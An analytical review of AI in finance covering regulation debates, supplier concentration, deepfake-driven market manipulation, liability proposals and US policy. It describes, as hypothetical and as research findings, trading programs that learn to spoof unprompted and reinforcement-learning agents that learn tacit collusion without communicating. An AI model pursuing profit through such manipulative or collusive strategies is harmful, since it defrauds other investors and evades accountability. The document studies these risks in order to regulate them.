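Magnuson rejects the precautionary view. He writes that new laws are justified only if current laws are known to be failing, and nobody had shown that in 2020. He expects self-regulation, through an industry body with the power to expel members, to work better than enforcement by outsiders, who know less about both the firms and the technology. Allen would reply that no firm, however expert its staff, can judge the danger to the system, because it cannot see what its competitors' programs are doing. Her argument is stronger on systemic risk, though Magnuson's point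 about expertise is stronger for an ordinary fault inside one firm. Both want regulators to feed test data into AI systems and study the results, and they differ mainly on whether a firm must wait for approval first.

Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, start from the same shortage of expertise but would hold individual managers responsible. After 2008 some countries made senior managers personally responsible for parts of their firms, and Zetzsche and colleagues would extend those duties to AI, in some cases with an independent review committee. At the bank in the example, a manager would have to answer for the lending program, and so would have a strong reason to ask questions before it goes into use. This approach works less well if the harm comes from several firms' programs reacting to one another, since each manager may have done the job properly.

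### Human judgment and the forecasting contests

Lin wrote in 2019 that people would remain the critical players in finance "for now" because of their judgment, especially about other people. Part of this argument is out of date. AI systems now routinely handle everyday phrases like "it's fine", and they have caught up with experts at predicting events, a task that requires judgment.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same questions. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap had been about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to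 people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

The forecasting contests do not show that AI can trade safely. The answer to a forecasting question does not depend on the forecasters, but a share price, as Magnuson points out, depends on what other investors believe, and a profitable pattern tends to vanish once enough of them trade on it. A large trade also moves the price, as the sell program did in the Flash Crash. Ten systems that make the same wrong forecast lose points, while ten funds that reach the same view and sell together can cause a crash. The contests therefore weaken Lin's claim that machines lack judgment, but not his worry about many similar programs.

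### Shared models and shared suppliers

Allen notes that in 2017 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, saw "no compelling financial stability risks" from new financial technology. Magnuson cites another report from that year, in which the board warned that a company selling AI or data to many banks could become systemically important without being a bank.

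The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority have since measured some of this dependence. In their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms already used AI. Outside suppliers provided about a third of the uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of those named for cloud computing, 44% for AI models and 33% for data. These figures point to concentration among the companies that serve banks, whereas Lin had expected the banks with the most data to become dominant.

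The same survey gives some reason for calm. Only 2% of the reported uses made decisions with no human involvement, and 17% relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. But the answers date from 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that if many firms used the same models or data, they could take similar positions and sell at the same time under stress. It added that a failure at a major AI supplier could disrupt many firms at once. A December 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, also listed uniform models and reliance on a few suppliers among the features of AI that could make a crisis worse.

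These are scenarios, and none of these reports identifies a market crash that shared AI models caused. The survey measured how much firms rely on the same suppliers, but not whether their programs trade alike. Regulators might find it hard to tell whether shared models had caused a crash. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) found that most authorities were still at an early stage of tracking AI in finance and lacked consistent data.

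## AI-driven market manipulation, opaque systems and who answers for them, 2017 to 2026

Market manipulation means deceiving other investors to move a price. In *The New Market Manipulation*, Lin (2017) calls schemes that work through computers and networks "cybernetic market manipulation" and describes four common methods.

Pinging, like the spoofing that Sarao admitted, uses orders that the trader means to cancel. A program rapidly places and withdraws them, and other programs' reactions can reveal that a large buyer or seller is waiting. A spoofer who wants to sell might post large orders to buy, wait for other programs to raise their bids in response to the apparent demand, sell to those programs, and then cancel the orders. Electronic front running means detecting someone's order on one exchange and reaching the next exchange before it does. Mass misinformation covers fake news and false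 company filings.

The best-known case of mass misinformation is the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, which briefly erased $136 billion. The false report of an attack on the White House reached 1.9 million followers at 1:07 p.m., according to Finextra's *AP Twitter hack sparks share sell off*, and the Dow fell by about 0.9%. Williams (2013), in *Markets and the perils of Twitter*, counted 1,181 retweets within six minutes. Prices recovered after the agency announced that the tweet was bogus, but anyone who had sold in those minutes still lost money.

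Share prices may typically recover quickly from fake news. WTOP's *Misinformation and the Stock Market* (2024) describes 2023 research that found fake news had short-term effects on US and European share prices. Bad news moved prices, while good news had no clear effect. Large companies suffered less than small ones.

### What AI adds

Lin returned to the subject in an Ohio State Law Journal article, which he summarised for a Columbia Law School blog in November 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, Lin (2025) calls AI "a clear and present danger to our money and our markets", mostly because it lowers the cost of manipulation. Pinging, spoofing and false rumours existed before AI, but it lets more people use them, and on a larger scale.

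Lin's main new worry is the financial deepfake, a fake image, recording or document made with AI to move a price. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online, and US share prices dipped, then recovered within minutes. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* (2025), which summarises Lin's article, puts the loss at $500 billion within minutes. That figure is probably several times too high. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%, according to press reports at the time, and its companies were worth roughly $35 trillion, so the loss was nearer $100 billion.

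In percentage terms, the Pentagon image lowered the market about a third as much as the 2013 tweet, which was one typed sentence. The 2013 hackers had no AI, but they controlled the account of a news agency that people and programs trusted. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a trusted source matters more than a realistic fake. Lin also cites a 1,000% rise in deepfake incidents between 2022 and 2023, but little can be concluded about markets without the starting number or the sums lost.

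The danger may be greater for a single small company, because fewer people check news about it. Jabotinsky and Lavi argue in *Seeing is Believing* that existing deepfake legislation is poorly suited to such targeted scams.

Lin expects hostile states to use these tools as well. In his summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he writes that a state could spread false information to damage a rival's economy, make money or hurt a foreign leader's chances, at far less cost and risk than a war. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility for the 2013 tweet, which shows that political attackers are interested. The tweet also shows how hard it is to do lasting harm with one false story. An attacker would do better to combine several, or to strike when markets are already nervous, as they were before the Flash Crash.

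### From links to opacity

In 2014 Lin's two systemic risks were "too linked to fail" and "too fast to save". His new pair is "too fast to stop" and "too opaque to understand". The change from "save" to "stop" reflects his new concern with misconduct, because false information may do damage before anyone can correct it.

"Too opaque to understand" is Lin's phrase for the risk that nobody can see why an AI system acted, and so can't correct it in time. People give a learning system a goal, but they may not understand the method it develops to reach it. Links between firms remain in the background of Lin's argument, but he no longer has a slogan for them.

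The new slogan is a mixed improvement. Opacity explains why a fault might last longer or return after a repair, but it does not spread a failure from one firm to another as links do, and the evidence on shared suppliers of AI and cloud computing supports the old slogan better. Markets were also hard to understand before they had learning systems. The sell program in the Flash Crash followed a rule that fits in one sentence, yet regulators needed months to reconstruct the day. Yadav (2016) points out in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that after a similar episode in US government bonds in October 2014, a joint official report found several possible contributing causes and no single one. In both cases, the difficulty lay in how the many programs reacted to one another.

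### When nobody chose the method

Opacity matters more for the law. Suppose a firm sets a learning program to maximize its profit from trading one stock. The program tries many patterns of orders and keeps the profitable ones. At some point it places large buy orders, the price rises before it cancels them, and it sells at a profit. It repeats the pattern, and after a month it trades exactly as a spoofer would. Nobody at the firm chose this method, and perhaps nobody there knows about it.

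To win a fraud case under Rule 10b-5, the SEC has to show that somebody intended to deceive, or perhaps that they recklessly ignored an obvious danger, though Yadav noted that it was still unclear whether recklessness is enough. The program has no intention that a court would recognise, and its developers intended to make money, which is legal. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, says manipulation law "has always been built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market" (2026). In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee expects causation to be a problem too, since it is hard to blame a firm for a result it could not have foreseen.

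The gap is narrower than Lin's article suggests. Ma and Wong (2025), in *Financial markets are being subjected to misinformation*, a report for US public radio, treat human-led manipulation as a separate category, and the old law works there. Someone who makes a deepfake of a chief executive to sink a share price intends to deceive. A firm that notices its program spoofing and leaves it running has also made a choice. The law is harder to apply to a firm that does not know what its program is doing, and it gives that firm a reason not to check, because what it finds could later prove recklessness.

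### Making the exchange pay, or the developer

Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argued in 2016 that all three usual standards of liability fail for trading algorithms. She thought any program written in advance for an uncertain market will sometimes go wrong, so her argument applied even to algorithms that do not learn.

Intent is easy to prove for a familiar trick such as spoofing, because computers record every order and investigators can read the program. Proving intent is much harder when disruption is a by-product of a lawful strategy. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, came under scrutiny in 2014 for sending exchanges bursts of 10,000 orders a second, almost none of which led to a trade. The firm said this was an error, and regulators accepted the explanation.

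Under a negligence standard, a firm is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. But some errors are unavoidable at these speeds, and a reasonable firm's small error can spread across every exchange. Strict liability would make a firm pay for any harm it caused, however careful it had been. Since every firm makes errors, regulators would punish the ones whose errors happened to do damage, and that damage could exceed everything a firm owns.

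Yadav proposes making exchanges pay when a trader on their market causes a disruption and cannot cover the losses. Exchanges see trouble first and can halt trading, but they also earn fees from the busiest traders, which makes them reluctant to be strict. They would pool money in a "market disruption fund", so each would have a reason to watch the others. Yadav would also consider slowing trading at sensitive moments, such as the release of official figures. She accepts that exchanges would raise their fees and that investors would probably bear some of the cost.

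Fletcher and Le (2022), in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*, would instead hold a particular person responsible. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, already requires anyone mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm to pass the same exam as traders. Fletcher and Le want FINRA to make that person answer for the algorithm's failings "without the need for deliberate misconduct". They would also regulate data quality and give regulators access to source code. The CFTC proposed such access in 2015, but strong industry objections probably defeated the proposal.

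Fletcher and Le's rule works well for the spoofing program, because a developer who will be blamed either way has a strong reason to check what the program is doing. Source code would help less, because a learning system's code shows how it learns but may show little of what it has learned. Fletcher and Le accept that code alone is not enough. But their rule cannot compensate anyone for a large loss, since no developer could pay for another Flash Crash. Yadav's fund could, so the two proposals complement each other despite their different starting points.

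Fletcher and Le differ from Lin on private regulation, as does Yadav. In 2017 Lin still wanted private supervision to be part of the defence against manipulation. Fletcher and Le would use self-regulation sparingly, because it requires firms to put the public's interest before their own. Yadav relies on private exchanges, but only after giving them something to lose.

Another solution is to judge trades by their effect rather than the trader's intent. Fletcher (2018), in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, argues that trades on the open market should count as manipulation only if they make the market less efficient and undermine its integrity. That test would cover the spoofing program, whoever designed it.

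### AI traders that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs can learn to collude without communicating. To see what traders could gain from colluding, suppose two of them know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and that every 100 shares they buy push the price up by $1. For simplicity, both pay the final price.

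| Shares bought by A and B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 and 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Both buyers earn more if they both hold back, but each is then tempted to buy more at the other's expense. If they compete, each buys 400. Holding back also leaves the price further from the true value of $112, and sellers get a worse deal.

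Dou and colleagues built a market based on a standard model from 1985, in which some traders have private information and others trade for unrelated reasons. They first worked out in theory when informed traders could collude. Then they replaced those traders with reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from the profit each action brings. The programs could not message each other, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to earn more than they would have under competition, and prices became less informative.

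Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens. In one, random trading is low and many investors pay little attention to information, so each program can infer from the price what the other is doing. Each learns to hold back as long as the price looks normal, and to trade aggressively once the other appears to have bought too much. The threat of this retaliation deters both programs from buying too much.

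In other conditions, the programs collude because they all make the same mistake. A program trades aggressively, random orders move the price against it, and it records a loss. It then avoids aggressive trades and never learns that the loss was bad luck. If all the programs do this, they all trade cautiously and all profit as a result. Because no program is responding to any other, there is not even a tacit agreement to prosecute.

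Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and requires intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word. But this rather supports Lin's point, because the sellers in the example lose the same $2 a share whether or not the buyers agreed on anything.

The artificial market is a more serious limitation. Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, explained that the programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, and repeat the same game until their behaviour settles. Real markets change before anything settles, and a new trader can arrive and take the profit the others are leaving. The experiment shows that collusion without communication is possible but does not estimate how common it is in real trading.

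This case is also hard for every proposal above. Fletcher and Le's approach could identify a responsible developer for each program, but each program has made only cautious, genuine trades. Yadav would make exchanges pay for disruptions, but this market looks calm. Fletcher's test of market efficiency comes closest to covering the case, but the harm comes from trading too little, and no trader has a duty to buy more.

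### Testing Lin's three recommendations

Lin first recommends using enforcement, which is quicker than waiting for Congress to agree on new laws. The SEC and the Justice Department would seek heavier penalties from brokers, asset managers and similar firms for misconduct involving AI, and go easier on firms that had tried to prevent it. He models this on federal sentencing guidelines, which give a convicted company a "culpability score" that rises with aggravating facts and falls if the company has a good compliance program.

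A heavier penalty has no effect if the law requires intent and nobody had it, because prosecutors cannot win the case. Past cases against firms that used algorithms mostly avoided this problem because people had lied. In 2011 the SEC charged three investment advisers with hiding an error in a computer model that had cost investors $217 million. In 2018 it charged the online adviser Wealthfront with making false statements about a program that was supposed to watch for certain trades but missed them in 31% of the relevant accounts (Fletcher and Le describe both cases).

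The recommendation works much better with duties that do not depend on intent, such as the market access rule that the SEC used against Knight Capital. Regulators can judge whether a firm tested and monitored its program without knowing why the program acted. Heavier penalties would also matter more for manipulation than they would have for Knight, whose fine was far smaller than its trading loss. A program that manipulates successfully makes money for the firm, so only the penalty gives the firm a reason to stop it.

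Fletcher and Le warn that relying too much on enforcement hurts small firms, which struggle to keep up with complicated rules, and discourages cautious firms from trying anything new. Lin accepts that firms need clear public guidance in advance, according to The Regulatory Review. But writing that guidance takes time, which would remove much of the speed he hoped to gain. Neither enforcement nor guidance deters anonymous hoaxers or foreign governments.

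Lin's second recommendation is for ordinary investors to hold broad, low-cost funds for the long term. He gave the same advice in 2017, crediting it to investors such as Warren Buffett and John Bogle. This protects the individual investor. If a fake report halves the price of a company that makes up 0.2% of a fund, the fund loses 0.1%. Diversification did not help against the 2013 tweet, which hit the whole index, but investors who did nothing for a few minutes lost nothing.

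Buying and holding index funds does little for the financial system. Fast traders would still set prices from minute to minute, and their programs would still react to false news. It might help slightly if fewer people sold in a panic. But an index fund buys shares without judging what they are worth, so if nearly everyone invested this way, fewer traders would be left to notice and correct a false price. Some investors also can't wait, because a fund whose customers want their money back has to sell at that day's price.

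The third recommendation is to update disclosures, examinations and stress tests for AI. In an ordinary stress test, regulators ask whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession. Lin would also test how firms react to false data made with AI. For example, a regulator could feed a convincing fake news report to a firm's trading program in a test environment and see how much the program sells and whether anyone steps in.

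This is the best of the three because it requires neither proof of intent nor an explanation of the system's reasoning. But a learning system may behave differently a month after the test, and testing one firm at a time would miss both the collusion in the experiment and the chain reaction of the Flash Crash. Regulators would therefore need to run several firms' programs together. Lin suggests that regulators use AI for this work, which might help with the staff shortage he has complained about since 2013.

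### US policy

The SEC's most ambitious proposal on AI addressed a different problem, conflicts of interest. In July 2023 it proposed that brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise these conflicts in their use of predictive technology, for example when an app encourages customers to trade because the firm earns money from each trade. Critics said that the definitions were far too wide. *Regulating AI Washing* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, summarises an article by one of these critics, Wang, who preferred transparency and targeted enforcement. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, which left ordinary investors with less protection than they might have had. However, the rule would not have settled who is responsible for a program that learns to spoof.

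The CFTC chose broad principles for its January 2021 rules, which require exchanges to manage the risks of electronic trading but largely let them decide how. A dissenting commissioner, Rostin Behnam, complained that the rules mostly restated what exchanges already did.

Enforcement is therefore the part of Lin's program closest to current practice. In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) wants the SEC to enforce the law aggressively against "AI-washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI. Existing law suits those cases because a person made the false statement. But lawyers are still discussing how it might apply to programs that find unlawful methods by themselves, as Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) shows.

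Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, thinks the law has to change. His studies with colleagues suggest that AI trading poses a "serious and imminent" problem for manipulation law, and they partly inspired a draft bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. In August 2026, Democrats on the House committee that oversees finance were still collecting views on AI. Better Markets (2026) urged them to give the public interest "a seat at the table before those rules harden".
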